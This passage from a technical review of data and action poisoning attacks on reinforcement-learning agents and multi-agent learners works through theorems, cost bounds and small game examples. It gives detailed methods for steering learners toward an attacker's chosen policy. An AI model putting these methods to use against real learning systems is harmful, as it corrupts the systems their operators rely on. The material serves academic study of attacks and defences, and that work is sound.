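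Here $S$ and $A$ are the numbers of states and actions, and $p$ sets the permitted chance of error. $L$ is a lower confidence bound, a value that the true $Q^\dagger$ almost certainly exceeds. An action the attacker has rarely sent has a small $N$ and therefore a very low $L$, so the attacker tries it. As the counts grow, $L$ approaches $Q^\dagger$ and the attacker settles on the worst action.

The probability $1/H$ is a compromise that keeps the attacker's estimate of $Q^\dagger$ stable. $Q^\dagger$ is the value of taking an action and then following the target policy, but an agent that is still learning often departs from that policy later in the episode. The attacker corrects for this by importance sampling, which reweights the data to match, on average, the policy it wants to evaluate. It ignores the later rewards if any later action that reached the environment was non-target. Otherwise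 it multiplies them by $H/(H-1)$ for each later step at which it substituted the target action. The product of these factors never exceeds $e$, about 2.72, so a single episode cannot distort the estimate much. If the attacker instead sent the worst action half the time, each factor would be 2, and the product could reach 512 in a ten-step episode.

The compromise raises the attack cost, because the target action now beats its alternatives by only $1/H$ of the original gap. With probability at least $1-4p$, Liu and Lai prove that

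$$\mathrm{Cost}\le\mathrm{Loss}\le\frac{H\big(R(T)+2H^2\sqrt{R(T)\log(1/p)}\big)}{\Delta_{\min}}+\frac{307\,SAH^4\log(2SAT/p)}{\Delta_{\min}^2}.$$

The last term comes from the search for the worst action, and it grows only logarithmically with $T$. However, $R(T)$ has a stricter meaning here than in the earlier bound. The attacker changes its replacement action as its estimates improve, so the agent's environment changes between episodes. The theorem therefore assumes a sublinear bound on dynamic regret, which compares the agent with the best policy for each episode.

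Liu and Lai avoid this assumption for one learner, UCB-H, a form of Q-learning that Jin, Allen-Zhu and colleagues published in 2018. UCB-H keeps an optimistic estimate of each action's value and always takes the action with the highest estimate. The optimism shrinks roughly like $1/\sqrt n$ after $n$ tries, so if the target action leads by a margin $g$, the agent stops returning to a worse action after on the order of $\log T/g^2$ tries. Liu and Lai's bound on cost and loss against UCB-H is therefore logarithmic in $T$. This is compatible with Rangi and colleagues' argument that some attacks have a cost of at least order $\sqrt T$, because their argument concerns learners built to withstand corrupted data.

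The first simulation used a ring of ten states with five possible moves and ran for a billion episodes of ten steps. Against UCB-H and two other learners, the cost and loss of LCB-H grew like $\log T$ and nearly matched those of an α-portion attacker who knew the environment and also used $\alpha=1/H$. The results were similar in a second simulation on a four-by-four grid, where the attacker wanted the agent to reach the final cell quickly but avoid a rewarding shortcut. The general bound is far too pessimistic for these runs. Rewards on the ring lie between 0.2 and 0.8, so the gap at the last step is at most 0.6, and the bound's search term exceeds 12 billion, while the simulation had only ten billion steps.

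Two later papers extend the attack beyond finite tables of states and actions. In *Action Poisoning Attacks on Linear Contextual Bandits*, Liu and Lai (2023) attacked learners that choose from a list of options after seeing a description of the current situation. They proved that a logarithmic number of replacements is enough to make LinUCB, a widely used algorithm, choose the attacker's option very frequently, whether or not the attacker knows the environment. *Provably Efficient Action-Manipulation Attack Against Continuous Reinforcement Learning* (2024) treats actions that vary continuously, such as a steering angle, where the attacker cannot try every replacement. An attacker who knows the environment needs an amount of manipulation of order $R(T)$, and one who doesn't needs additional manipulation to explore, which is also sublinear.

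### Why action poisoning fails in some games

Liu and Lai's 2023 multi-agent paper opens its analysis with an impossibility result, Theorem 1. The proof uses the game from the first section, in which both agents earn 1 if they cooperate, 0.1 if they defect and 0.5 if their choices differ. The attacker knows the game completely and wants both to defect. Call the payoffs after the attack $w$, $x$, $y$ and $z$:

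| | Agent 2 cooperates | Agent 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 cooperates** | $w$ | $x$ |
| **Agent 1 defects** | $y$ | $z$ |

One number per cell is enough because the agents' true payoffs are always equal, and replacing actions keeps them equal. The argument runs as follows:

1. The attacker follows a fixed rule, so, as shown earlier, none of the four payoffs can fall below 0.1.
2. Joint cooperation must not be an $\epsilon$-approximate CCE, or the agents might settle there. One agent must therefore gain more than $\epsilon$ by defecting alone, which means that $x>w+\epsilon$ or $y>w+\epsilon$. Take the case of $x$; the other is the same with the agents' roles exchanged.
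3. The cell with payoff $x$ must not be an $\epsilon$-approximate CCE either. Agent 2 could leave it by cooperating, but that leads to $w$, which is lower. Agent 1 must therefore gain by defecting, so $z>x+\epsilon$.
4. Together these give $z>w+2\epsilon\ge 0.1+2\epsilon$. Liu and Lai use the weaker inequality $z>0.1+\epsilon$, which is enough for their purpose.
5. Joint defection truly pays 0.1. To raise its average above that, the attacker must sometimes replace the actions of agents who have both defected, as it wanted.
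6. If the attack succeeds, the agents both defect in nearly every round, so these replacements add up to a cost proportional to $T$.

With $\epsilon=0.05$, joint defection must yield an average reward above 0.2. The attacker can raise it with the fewest replacements by turning some joint defections into joint cooperation, which adds 0.9 each time and replaces two actions. This takes at least 0.22 replacements per round on average, or about 220,000 over a million rounds. Such an attack would succeed, since the theorem only rules out success with few replacements.

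Suppose the attacker does not change the agents' actions when both defect. The most it can do is replace every other pair of actions with joint defection, so that all four cells give a reward of 0.1. The agents then have no regret whatever they do. Some learners may drift towards defection, but others may cooperate forever while the attacker replaces both of their actions in every round.

The fixed rule in the first step is a real restriction. An attacker can adapt the shrinking reward changes of Ma and colleagues, described in the previous section, to an attack that only replaces actions, which Liu and Lai do not consider. In round $t$, let the attacker send joint cooperation with probability $q_t=t^{-1/4}$ if both agents defected, with probability $q_t/2$ if one did and never if both cooperated. Otherwise it sends joint defection. The average payoffs with two, one and no defectors are then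 $0.1+0.9q_t$, $0.1+0.45q_t$ and $0.1$, so defecting is better by $0.45q_t$ whatever the partner does. An agent whose regret stays below $\sqrt T$ can cooperate at most about $2.2\,T^{3/4}$ times. The attacker replaces about $2.7\,T^{3/4}$ actions of obedient agents, so the total cost and loss are sublinear. This works only against learners whose guarantees hold when payoffs change, such as the adversarial bandit algorithms inside V-learning. The replacement rate also falls very slowly, and after 100 million rounds the attacker still overrides one joint defection in a hundred.

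The proof depends little on there being several agents. Joint defection fails as a target because the environment contains nothing worse, as was true of action C in the single-agent example.

### Condition 1 and the d-portion attack

For other targets, action poisoning alone can work. Liu and Lai's Condition 1 requires that, in every state $s$ and at every step $h$, there be one joint action $\mathbf a$ that is worse than the target for all agents at once:

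$$V_{i,h}^{\pi^\dagger}(s)>Q_{i,h}^{\pi^\dagger}(s,\mathbf a)\quad\text{for every agent } i.$$

If several joint actions qualify, the attacker uses the one that maximizes the smallest loss any agent suffers, called the punishment. The attack fails if the attacker sends the punishment whenever any agent deviates, although this seems the natural extension of the α-portion attack. Once agent 2 has deviated, agent 1 receives the punishment whether or not it follows the target. Both agents can then go on deviating without regret, and the attacker has to keep replacing their actions.

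The d-portion attack solves this by making the punishment more likely with each additional deviation. If all $m$ agents choose their target actions, the attacker does nothing. If only $n$ of them do, it sends the full target joint action with probability

$$\frac12+\frac{n}{2m}$$

and the punishment otherwise. Each agent's own deviation moves $1/(2m)$ of the probability from the target to the punishment, however many others have deviated. With a single agent, this is the α-portion attack with $\alpha=1/2$.

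Suppose the attacker wants agent 1 to cooperate and agent 2 to defect, which gives each agent a reward of 0.5. Joint defection gives each 0.1 and serves as the punishment. If one agent deviates, the attacker sends the target joint action to the environment three quarters of the time and joint defection otherwise, so the average reward is $0.75\times0.5+0.25\times0.1=0.4$. If both deviate, it sends each of these two joint actions half the time, and the average is 0.3.

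| | Agent 2 cooperates | Agent 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 cooperates** | 0.4 | 0.5 (target) |
| **Agent 1 defects** | 0.3 | 0.4 |

Agent 1 gains 0.1 by cooperating, whatever agent 2 does, and agent 2 gains 0.1 by defecting. Joint cooperation has a true reward of 1 but now appears to give 0.4. With regret of at most $\sqrt T$, each agent deviates at most $10\sqrt T$ times. Counting cell by cell, the expected number of replaced actions is at most $20\sqrt T$, or 20,000 over a million rounds. Some of these replacements occur when both agents cooperate. Agent 1 has then done what the attacker wants, but in a quarter of such rounds the attacker changes agent 1's action to defection to punish agent 2.

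Liu and Lai prove that the target policy is a Nash equilibrium under the d-portion attack (Theorem 3). If this policy can reach every state at every step, it is also the only coarse correlated equilibrium (CCE). The proof starts at the last step, where the target action strictly dominates the others, and works backwards.

The paper also claims, incorrectly, that no other policy is an $\epsilon$-approximate CCE for any $\epsilon$ below $\Delta_{\min}/2$, where $\Delta_{\min}$ is now the smallest difference between the target and the punishment for any agent, state and step. In the example, $\Delta_{\min}$ is 0.4, so the claim covers every $\epsilon$ below 0.2. But a mediator could recommend joint cooperation half the time and joint defection the other half. It would never recommend the target, yet an agent that committed in advance to its own target action would gain only 0.05. The error doesn't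 affect the cost bounds, which depend on dominance.

Theorem 4 gives those bounds for agents whose regret is at most $R(T)$:

$$\mathbb E[\mathrm{Loss1}]\le\frac{2m^2R(T)}{\Delta_{\min}},\qquad \mathbb E[\mathrm{Cost}]\le\frac{2m^3R(T)}{\Delta_{\min}}.$$

The cost has an extra factor of $m$ because the attacker can end up replacing every agent's action when only one agent deviates. In the example, the formula gives a cost of up to $40\sqrt T$, twice the direct count. For games of more than one step, the printed bounds appear to be too small by a factor of $m$. The proof derives an inequality for the sum of all agents' regrets, but its last line replaces that sum with one agent's regret. Correcting this does not change the growth rate.

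Unlike Theorem 3, Theorem 4 also requires that, at every step, the smallest gap between target and punishment, over all agents and states, be at least as large as the sum of the largest gaps at all later steps. This condition is needed because replacing an action changes the next state as well as the reward, so an agent's loss from deviating now depends on how the other agents behave in later states. If they deviate there, obeying now might lead to a worse state than deviating would. The condition makes the immediate gap large enough to outweigh that possible loss. The problem does not arise with a single agent because there are no other agents to disrupt later play.

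This is a severe restriction in long episodes. A game with the same gap at every step satisfies it when episodes have two steps but not when they have three. The gaps must at least double with each step back from the second-to-last, so in a ten-step game the gap at the first step must be at least 256 times the largest gap at the last. The first gap cannot exceed 10, the most an agent can earn in an episode, which limits the gap at the last step to about 0.04. $\Delta_{\min}$ can be no larger than that, so the loss bound for two agents is at least 200 times $R(T)$.

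The extra condition in Theorem 4 is sufficient but not necessary, as one of Liu and Lai's simulations illustrates. They attacked V-learning agents for ten million episodes of a two-step game in which the first joint action affects the next state. When the target was for both agents to defect in every state, Condition 1 failed, and the cost and loss of the d-portion attack grew linearly. They then changed the target to cooperation in two states and defection in the third, where joint defection gives a reward of 0.9. Condition 1 now held, and both cost and loss grew sublinearly. But the extra condition still failed, because the gap, calculated from the game's payoffs, is 0.72 at the first step and reaches 0.9 at the second.

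### Competitive games

Condition 1 suits games in which the agents' interests are aligned, because a single outcome can then hurt everyone. Liu and Lai do not test it on pure competition, and the following derivation is not in their paper. In a two-player constant-sum game, the two rewards always add up to the same number, so the two action-values at any given step do too. Any joint action that is worse than the target for one player is therefore better for the other by the same amount. No punishment can hurt both players, so Condition 1 fails for every target in every such game.

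Action poisoning may still succeed. One example is a one-step game in which the table shows the row player's average reward and the column player receives one minus that amount. The attacker wants the players to choose row 2 and column 1.

| True game | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Row 1** | 1 | 0 |
| **Row 2** | 0.3 (target) | 0.6 |

Without an attack, the row player can guarantee itself an average of about 0.46 by mixing its rows, so the target, at 0.3, favours the column player. The attacker leaves the target alone and chooses the punishment according to who deviated:

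- If only the row player deviates, the attacker sends row 1 and column 2, where the row player gets 0.
- If only the column player deviates, it sends row 1 and column 1, where the column player gets 0.
- If both deviate, it sends the target.

| After the attack | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Row 1** | 0 | 0.3 |
| **Row 2** | 0.3 (target) | 1 |

Row 2 now beats row 1 by 0.3 against column 1 and by 0.7 against column 2. The column player's rewards are one minus the row player's, so column 1 beats column 2 by 0.3 against row 1 and by 0.7 against row 2. Each player's target action is therefore strictly dominant. With regret of at most $\sqrt T$, each player deviates from it at most about $3.3\sqrt T$ times, and the expected cost is at most $10\sqrt T$.

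The same idea works in any one-step game, with any number of agents $m$, if the target isn't the worst possible outcome for any of them. For each agent $i$, the attacker picks a punishment, which is a joint action that gives that agent $\Delta_i$ less reward than the target. When some agents deviate, the attacker sends each deviator's punishment with probability $1/m$ and the target with the remaining probability. Deviating then lowers agent $i$'s average reward by $\Delta_i/m$, regardless of what the others do, because agent $i$'s punishment replaces the target with probability $1/m$. The other agents' punishments may help or hurt agent $i$, but they are equally likely whether it deviates or not.

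So in one-step games, the single-agent requirement, applied to each agent separately, can replace the stronger Condition 1. This requirement is also necessary for an attacker that uses a fixed rule and leaves the target actions unchanged. If the target already gives some agent its lowest possible reward, as joint defection does in the proof of Theorem 1, no replacement can make that agent's deviations look worse than obeying. In longer games, the advantage of obeying still depends on how the other agents play later, so a cost bound for these separate punishments would need an assumption that serves the same purpose as Theorem 4's extra condition.

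## Reward poisoning in one-shot games and in recorded data

Liu and Lai prove in their Theorem 2 that an attacker who changes only rewards can fail in longer games, even with full knowledge of the game, because a deviation may lead to later rewards that outweigh any permitted penalty. A one-shot game has no later rewards, so the attacker only needs the target action's reward to be above the lowest permitted reward, and can then give any deviation a lower reward.

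### One-shot games

Suppose the lowest permitted reward is zero and every agent receives at least $\eta$ when all agents choose their target actions. The attacker leaves those rewards unchanged. When any agent deviates, the attacker gives each agent the reward it would have received if all had chosen their target actions, minus $\eta$ if that agent deviated. Liu and Lai's $\eta$-gap attack takes this form when $H=1$. Deviating lowers an agent's reward by exactly $\eta$ whatever the others do, so the target action is strictly dominant, and each agent deviates at most $R(T)/\eta$ times.

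This works on the target that defeated action poisoning. Joint defection pays each agent 0.1, so the attacker can use $\eta=0.1$:

| After the attack | Agent 2 cooperates | Agent 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 cooperates** | 0, 0 | 0, 0.1 |
| **Agent 1 defects** | 0.1, 0 | 0.1, 0.1 (target) |

When both agents cooperate, the attacker changes their rewards by a total of 2, since both fall from 1 to 0. When only one cooperates, the total change is 0.9, ignoring noise. If each agent's regret stays below $\sqrt T$, each cooperates at most $10\sqrt T$ times, and the total change over all rounds is at most $20\sqrt T$.

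### Redesigning a game

Ma and colleagues use a different table of rewards. Their designer knows the original payoffs, the players' possible actions and how fast the players' regret grows. Before each round, the designer commits to a payoff for every joint action. Each player then sees only its own payoff, not the other players' actions or payoffs.

The paper states payoffs as losses, which players try to keep low. Let $\ell_i^\circ(\mathbf a^\dagger)$ be player $i$'s original loss under the target joint action, and suppose it lies at least $\rho$ inside both ends of the permitted range. If $d$ of the $m$ players choose their target actions, the new loss is

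$$\ell_i(\mathbf a)=\begin{cases}\ell_i^\circ(\mathbf a^\dagger)-\left(1-\dfrac{d}{m}\right)\rho & \text{if player } i \text{ chose its target action,}\\[2mm] \ell_i^\circ(\mathbf a^\dagger)+\dfrac{d}{m}\,\rho & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The formula in effect transfers $\rho/m$ from every deviator to every obedient player. A player who stops obeying no longer receives $\rho/m$ from each of the other deviators and starts giving $\rho/m$ to each of the other obedient players. With $m-1$ other players, it loses $(m-1)\rho/m$ in total, however many of them obey. The target is therefore dominant by that amount. The losses at the target are unchanged, so the earlier regret argument gives a cost of order $\sqrt T$ if the players' regret is of that order.

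Ma and colleagues apply this to the prisoner's dilemma, with a designer who wants both prisoners to stay silent. The permitted losses run from 1 to 5, and $\rho=1$.

| Choices | Original losses | Redesigned losses | Cost of the round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both stay silent (target) | 2, 2 | 2, 2 | 0 |
| Player 1 silent, player 2 betrays | 5, 1 | 1.5, 2.5 | 5 |
| Player 1 betrays, player 2 silent | 1, 5 | 2.5, 1.5 | 5 |
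| Both betray | 4, 4 | 4, 4 | 0 |

Silence now beats betrayal by 0.5 against a silent partner and by 2.5 against a partner who betrays. The formula would lower the losses for joint betrayal from 4 to 2 each, but the designer leaves them at 4 because the higher loss only makes betrayal less attractive. This avoids a total change of 4 in every round of joint betrayal. In simulation, both players stayed silent in 85% of rounds over 10,000 rounds and in 99% over ten million. The designer's average change to the losses fell from 0.71 to 0.03 per round, although the total change rose from 7,100 to 300,000.

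A benevolent designer can use the same method. In another simulation, two farmers shared a pasture, and the price of a sheep fell as they grazed more sheep. In the original game's equilibrium, each farmer grazes 12 sheep, but their combined earnings are highest with 20 in total. The redesigned game led them to graze 10 each in 98% of ten million rounds.

The fines only move payoffs between players, so if the target's losses add up to zero, the losses in every other cell do too, and the redesigned game is zero-sum. In a two-player zero-sum game, the average play of no-regret players approaches a Nash equilibrium, which here is the target. The players would conclude that the target is an equilibrium of an ordinary zero-sum game. The $\eta$-gap attack also makes the target dominant, but it fines deviators without transferring the fines to other players, so the payoffs no longer add up to zero.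 The cost-saving adjustment in the prisoner's dilemma has the same drawback.

When the target's loss lies at the edge of the permitted range, Ma and colleagues blend two games. In one version of rock-paper-scissors, the designer wants the row player to choose rock and the column player to choose paper, so that the row player always loses. The designer starts with a game in which this outcome counts as a tie and is dominant by 0.5, then gradually shifts the weight towards a game in which the row player loses whatever either player does. In one simulation, this margin was 0.125 by round 1,000 and 0.02 by round ten million.

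Suppose regret is of order $T^{\alpha}$ and the weight on the first game at round $t$ is $t^{\alpha+\epsilon-1}$. The number of rounds in which players miss the target is then of order $T^{1-\epsilon}$, and the cost is of order $T^{1-\epsilon}+T^{\alpha+\epsilon}$. A larger $\epsilon$ slows the shift, which keeps the incentive strong for longer but makes target play more expensive. For $\alpha=1/2$, the cost bound is lowest at $\epsilon=1/4$, which gives the $T^{3/4}$ rate described earlier. In the simulations, the cost was lowest with $\epsilon$ between 0.3 and 0.4, so the bound does not predict the best setting well.

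### Editing a dataset before the agents learn

Some agents learn only from a fixed file of past play, without collecting their own data. In *Reward-Poisoning Attacks on Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, McMahan and colleagues (2022) studied an attacker who edits such a file before the agents read it. Each record holds a state, a joint action and a reward for every agent. The attacker changes only the rewards, and the size of the attack is measured as the sum of the absolute changes.

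The attacker aims to make the target a dominant-strategy equilibrium, in which every agent's target action is strictly dominant by at least a margin $\iota$. It then has to assume only that agents avoid dominated actions. However, the agents may allow for error in a small sample, and different algorithms do so differently. The attacker therefore makes the target dominant in every game that is plausible given the edited file. If $\hat R_i$ is agent $i$'s average reward in the edited file and $w$ is the half-width of the range of plausible values around it, the central constraint for a one-shot game is

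$$\hat R_i(a_i^\dagger,\mathbf a_{-i})-w(a_i^\dagger,\mathbf a_{-i})\ \ge\ \hat R_i(a_i,\mathbf a_{-i})+w(a_i,\mathbf a_{-i})+\iota .$$

The condition must hold for every agent $i$, every alternative $a_i$ to its target action $a_i^\dagger$, and every combination $\mathbf a_{-i}$ of the others' actions. All edited rewards must stay between $-b$ and $b$. The constraints are linear in the edited rewards, so a linear program finds the attack that changes the rewards least. For longer episodes, the attacker computes upper and lower bounds on the action-values, working back from the last step, and can still write the problem as a linear program.

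Later states are less of an obstacle when poisoning recorded data than in a live attack. The attacker can set an agent's reward to $b$ wherever it took its target action and to $-b$ everywhere else. Following the target then earns the maximum total reward from every state onwards, so the agent cannot gain by deviating, whatever state that leads to. A live attacker who raised rewards for target play in this way would have to keep altering them at nearly every step, but the offline attacker edits each record once.

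Sampling error can still make the attack infeasible. The attack is guaranteed to be feasible if $\iota\le 2b-(H+1)w$ for every state, step and joint action. Suppose there are two agents with two actions each, rewards between $-1$ and $1$, a margin of 0.1 and 95% confidence. With the half-widths that Wu and colleagues suggest, meeting this condition requires about 20 records of each joint action in a one-shot game, and about 1,200 records of each combination of state, step and joint action in a game with ten states and ten steps.

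### Joint attacks and the coverage of the data

An attacker could instead poison each agent's data as if that agent were alone. Wu and colleagues use the following game to show that this can waste effort. The attacker wants both agents to choose action 1.

| | Agent 2 chooses 1 | Agent 2 chooses 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 chooses 1** | 3, 3 (target) | 1, 2 |
| **Agent 1 chooses 2** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

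Action 1 already beats action 2 by 1 against either choice, so with enough data the joint attack doesn't need to change any rewards. A single-agent attack ignores the partner's action and compares the average reward of each action. Suppose the data contain nine records of each outcome where the agents choose different actions and one record of each outcome where they choose the same action. Agent 1's average reward is then 1.2 for action 1 and 1.8 for action 2. To reverse the order, the attacker must change ten rewards by more than 0.6 each, or more than 6 in total. Agent 2's data are the mirror image, so attacking the agents separately requires a total change of more than 12.

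Dominance has to hold even against combinations of actions that nobody would play. If a joint action never appears in the recorded data, the attacker has no record of it to edit, and some learners may assume a value for it that breaks the dominance. Wu and colleagues therefore require every joint action to appear in every state at every step.

They bound the cost through dominance gaps. For one agent and one combination of the others' actions, the gap is how far the target action falls short of its required lead, which includes an allowance for sampling error. Let $\Delta$ be the sum of these gaps at one step, plus a small correction for rewards that would leave the permitted range. The minimum cost of poisoning that step on its own lies between $N_{\min}\Delta$ and $N_{\max}\Delta$, where $N_{\min}$ and $N_{\max}$ are the smallest and largest numbers of records for any state and joint action.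 Extra data narrow the range of plausible games and make an attack feasible, but also give the attacker more records to edit.

The number of gaps grows exponentially with the number of agents. With ten agents and two actions each, every agent faces 512 combinations of the others' actions, which gives 5,120 gaps in each state. In the datasets Wu and colleagues construct to require the largest reward changes, every gap exceeds $2b$. With $b=1$, the attacker must then change the rewards by a total of more than 10,240 times the number of records per joint action, even in a one-shot game. Wu and colleagues present this as a consequence of assuming so little about the learners.

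### Faking a Nash equilibrium

An attacker who assumes that the agents compute a Nash equilibrium can edit far less. *Data Poisoning to Fake a Nash Equilibrium in Markov Games* (Wu, McMahan and colleagues, 2023) covers two-player zero-sum games with deterministic targets. In a zero-sum game, a deterministic joint action is the only Nash equilibrium exactly when each player would get a lower reward by deviating alone. The attacker therefore has to control only the rewards for joint actions in which at least one player chooses its target action. With ten actions per player, these are 19 of the 100 joint actions.

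In one rock-paper-scissors example, the dataset contains one record of each of the five joint actions that include rock. The attacker wants both players to choose rock. The linear program changes the row player's reward for rock against paper from $-1$ to 0.01 and for paper against rock from 1 to $-0.01$, a total change of 2.02. Either player now does slightly worse by switching to paper while the other stays with rock. Giving the highest possible reward to a player who stays with rock while the other deviates would also work, but requires a total change of 4. The dominant-strategy attack is impossible here because the dataset lacks the other four joint actions.

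A second experiment used matching pennies, in which the players show heads or tails, with random rewards and both players' target set to heads.

| Records per joint action | Unique Nash equilibrium | Dominant-strategy equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.06 | 2.06 |
| 10 | 9.09 | 18.31 |
| 100 | 99.47 | 198.38 |

Making a strategy dominant appears to require twice as much change to the rewards, but this may not be because dominance is a stronger goal. At the average rewards, if the game stays zero-sum, raising the row player's reward for heads against tails by just over 1 is enough to make heads dominant for both players. The dominant-strategy attack was built for general games and treats the two players' rewards separately, so it probably counts the same change twice.

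### Modifying a game that players can see

Neither kind of data attack can reliably install a mixed equilibrium, in which players randomise. A player randomises between two actions only if they have exactly equal value, and because of sampling error, the plausible games include some in which the values differ slightly. In *Minimally Modifying a Markov Game to Achieve Any Nash Equilibrium and Value*, Wu, McMahan and colleagues (2023) avoid this problem by giving the players the exact payoffs of the modified zero-sum game.

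The designer chooses a target equilibrium and a range for the game's value, which is the row player's average payoff in equilibrium. The designer can modify the rewards to make the target the unique equilibrium, with a value in that range, if and only if both players mix the same number of actions in every state and the range includes a number strictly between the lowest and highest possible payoffs. If the players mix different numbers of actions, the equilibrium can't be unique. For example, if one player mixes three actions and the other mixes two, the first player's three probabilities have to meet only two conditions: they add up to one, and they make the opponent's two actions equally good. Many sets of probabilities meet both conditions, so other equilibria exist near the target.

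Uniqueness also requires a certain matrix of payoffs to be invertible, which is hard to impose during optimisation. The algorithm first ignores this requirement and solves a problem with linear constraints. It then adds to the solution a tiny random multiple of a generalised rock-paper-scissors game whose only equilibrium is the target and whose value is zero. With probability one, the resulting game has the target as its unique equilibrium. The method took about ten seconds on a laptop for one-shot games with 512 actions per player.

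One of the examples is a simplified version of two-finger Morra, in which the row player loses an average of 1/12 per round in equilibrium. The algorithm makes the game fair without changing the equilibrium:

| | Original game | | Modified game | |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| | **Column 1** | **Column 2** | **Column 1** | **Column 2** |
| **Row 1** | 2 | −3 | 2.04 | −2.86 |
| **Row 2** | −3 | 4 | −2.86 | 4 |

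### One-off and cumulative costs

The changes to Morra add up to about 0.33. Wu and colleagues call such a sum the one-time cost of altering a published table. They also define a forever cost, which weights each change by how often the players reach that outcome in equilibrium. For Morra this is 1/12 per round, or about 83,000 over a million rounds. It can't be lower if the equilibrium stays the same, since the row player's average payoff has to rise by 1/12. A deterministic target can have a forever cost of zero, because the designer can often leave the target's payoff unchanged and alter only the payoffs of outcomes that the players eventually stop playing.

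Two reward changes that are equally large when made once can therefore add up to very different totals in live play. In the cooperation game, suppose the file has one record of each joint action and the attacker wants defection to dominate by 0.05. Against a partner who defects, an agent earns 0.5 by cooperating and 0.1 by defecting. The attacker can lower the 0.5 to 0.05 or raise the 0.1 to 0.55. Either edit changes the file by 0.45, so the linear program's objective is the same for both. In live play, the attacker has to make the first change only when that agent cooperates while its partner defects, which becomes rare. The second change adds 0.45 per agent in every round of joint defection, which comes to nearly 900,000 for two agents over a million rounds if the attack succeeds.

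The totals also depend on different quantities. Copying every record ten times multiplies the one-off total for recorded data by ten, although the average rewards stay the same. The cumulative total in Liu and Lai's setting depends on how long the agents play and how quickly they stop deviating. This total leaves out joint actions that the agents never play, whereas a dominant-strategy attack on recorded data may have to edit the rewards for every joint action. A total of 2.02 for five records of rock-paper-scissors and a bound of $20\sqrt T$ for live play therefore don't show which attack needs less poisoning.

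### Editing a recorded action

When an attacker replaces action $a$ with $\tilde a$ during play, the reward and next state come from $\tilde a$. Making the same change in a data file alters only the action's label, so the recorded reward and next state still come from $a$.

In the earlier single-agent example of the exchange attack, a live attacker has to keep swapping A and the target, B, and the agent keeps receiving a reward of 0.9. Swapping the labels in a file produces the same false averages with one edit per record. An agent trained on that file then chooses B and receives 0.5 from the environment.

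Relabelling can also remove every record of an action, whereas a live attacker cannot stop an agent from recording the actions it chose. This may work against the attacker. Wu and colleagues warn that relabelling every action as the target may fail against learners that penalise missing data. It can fail even against a simple learner that uses average rewards and assigns zero to any unrecorded joint action. In their rock-paper-scissors file, if the attacker relabels all five records as rock against rock, the rewards of 0, −1, 1, 1 and −1 average zero. The learner then values all nine joint actions at zero, so every joint policy is an equilibrium.

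## Poisoning actions and rewards together

An attacker who can only replace actions cannot punish deviations from the target when the target is already the worst available outcome. If the attacker can only change rewards, it cannot stop a deviation from leading to states with higher rewards. Rangi and colleagues showed that, against a single agent, an attacker who does both avoids both problems. Liu and Lai then applied the same approach to several agents.

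### A single agent with bounded rewards

Rangi and colleagues use a small example to prove that the attacker needs both kinds of poisoning. The example has two states, A and B, and each episode has two steps. In either state, the agent can stay or switch to the other. The average reward for switching is 1 in both states, while the average reward for staying is 0.25 in A and 0.6 in B. The attacker wants the agent always to stay, but it must keep rewards between 0 and 1 and may intervene only when the agent chooses to switch.

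Suppose an episode starts in A and the agent stays at the second step. The table gives the agent's total reward for each first choice when the attacker makes switching look as bad as it can.

| First choice | No attack | Rewards only | Actions only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay (target) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Switch | 1.6 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

An attacker who can poison only rewards can give the agent zero reward for switching, but the agent still arrives in B and receives 0.6 there. If the attacker can poison only actions, it can turn the switch into a stay, but the agent then receives exactly what it would have received by following the target, so it has no reason to prefer the target. An attacker who can poison both can turn the switch into a stay and withhold the first step's reward, so the agent receives only the 0.25 from the second step.

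Both failures depend partly on the ban on interfering with target actions. The actions-only attack ends in a tie, which the attacker could break by occasionally turning an obedient stay into a switch, at a rate that shrinks over time as in the earlier example of joint defection. The rewards-only attack falls short by 0.1, but only because the ban also protects the reward for staying in B. If every episode starts in A, an obedient agent never sees B, so the attacker could cut all rewards in B to zero and would have to change them only after a deviation. The two-step game that Liu and Lai use, described below, does not allow this, because obedient agents reach its high-reward state in one episode out of ten.

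### The cost of the combined attack

In the combined attack, the attacker does nothing when the agent chooses the target action. When the agent chooses any other action, the attacker sends the target action to the environment instead and changes the resulting reward to 0, the lowest permitted reward. The attacker needs to know the target policy and that minimum, but not the environment's rewards or transition probabilities.

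Let $\mu_{\min}$ be the lowest average reward that the target action pays in any state. For a learner whose regret over $K$ episodes of $H$ steps is of order $\sqrt K H^{\alpha}$, where $\alpha\ge 1$ is a constant, Rangi and colleagues prove that the number of replaced actions and the total change to rewards are each at most of order

$$\frac{\sqrt K\,H^{\alpha}}{\mu_{\min}},$$

up to logarithmic factors and with high probability. For a fixed episode length, this is order $\sqrt T$. In the example, starting from A, each deviation costs the agent 0.25. If its regret stays below $\sqrt K$, it deviates at most 4,000 times in a million episodes. Each deviation costs the attacker 1.25 on average, so the total is at most 5,000.

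An attacker who knows the average rewards could instead give a deviating agent a reward only $\epsilon$ below the target action's. Rangi and colleagues' bound for this version replaces $\mu_{\min}$ with $\epsilon$, and is never better because $\epsilon$ can't exceed $\mu_{\min}$. A smaller penalty removes less reward each time, but the agent takes longer to learn and the attacker has to replace more actions. With $\epsilon=0.05$, the limit in the example rises from 5,000 to 21,000, ignoring noise.

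The matching lower bound uses the earlier BARBAR-RL argument, so it covers only attacks that must succeed against every such learner. Against UCB-H, the cost of the combined attack should grow only logarithmically. The lower bound also doesn't show that the cost must rise as $\mu_{\min}$ falls, and that dependence may be specific to this attack.

### Unbounded rewards

An attacker that can send rewards of any size doesn't need to replace actions. In the example, a reward just below −0.1 for switching from A is enough, because adding the 0.6 that follows in B gives a total below 0.5. But to choose that number, the attacker has to know where switching leads.

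Rangi and colleagues avoid this by using a penalty large enough for any transition probabilities. Their attacker keeps upper and lower confidence bounds on the average reward of every action in every state. When the agent deviates at step $h$, the attacker replaces its reward with

$$L_h^\dagger-\epsilon-(H-h)\,(U_{\max}-L_{\min}),$$

where $L_h^\dagger$ is the lower bound for the target action in the current state, $U_{\max}$ is the highest upper bound for any action in any state, and $L_{\min}$ is the lowest lower bound. The last term assumes that obeying leads to the worst possible future and deviating to the best. With accurate estimates, switching from A at the first step gets a reward of $-0.5-\epsilon$, against the $-0.1-\epsilon$ that an attacker who knew the transitions could use.

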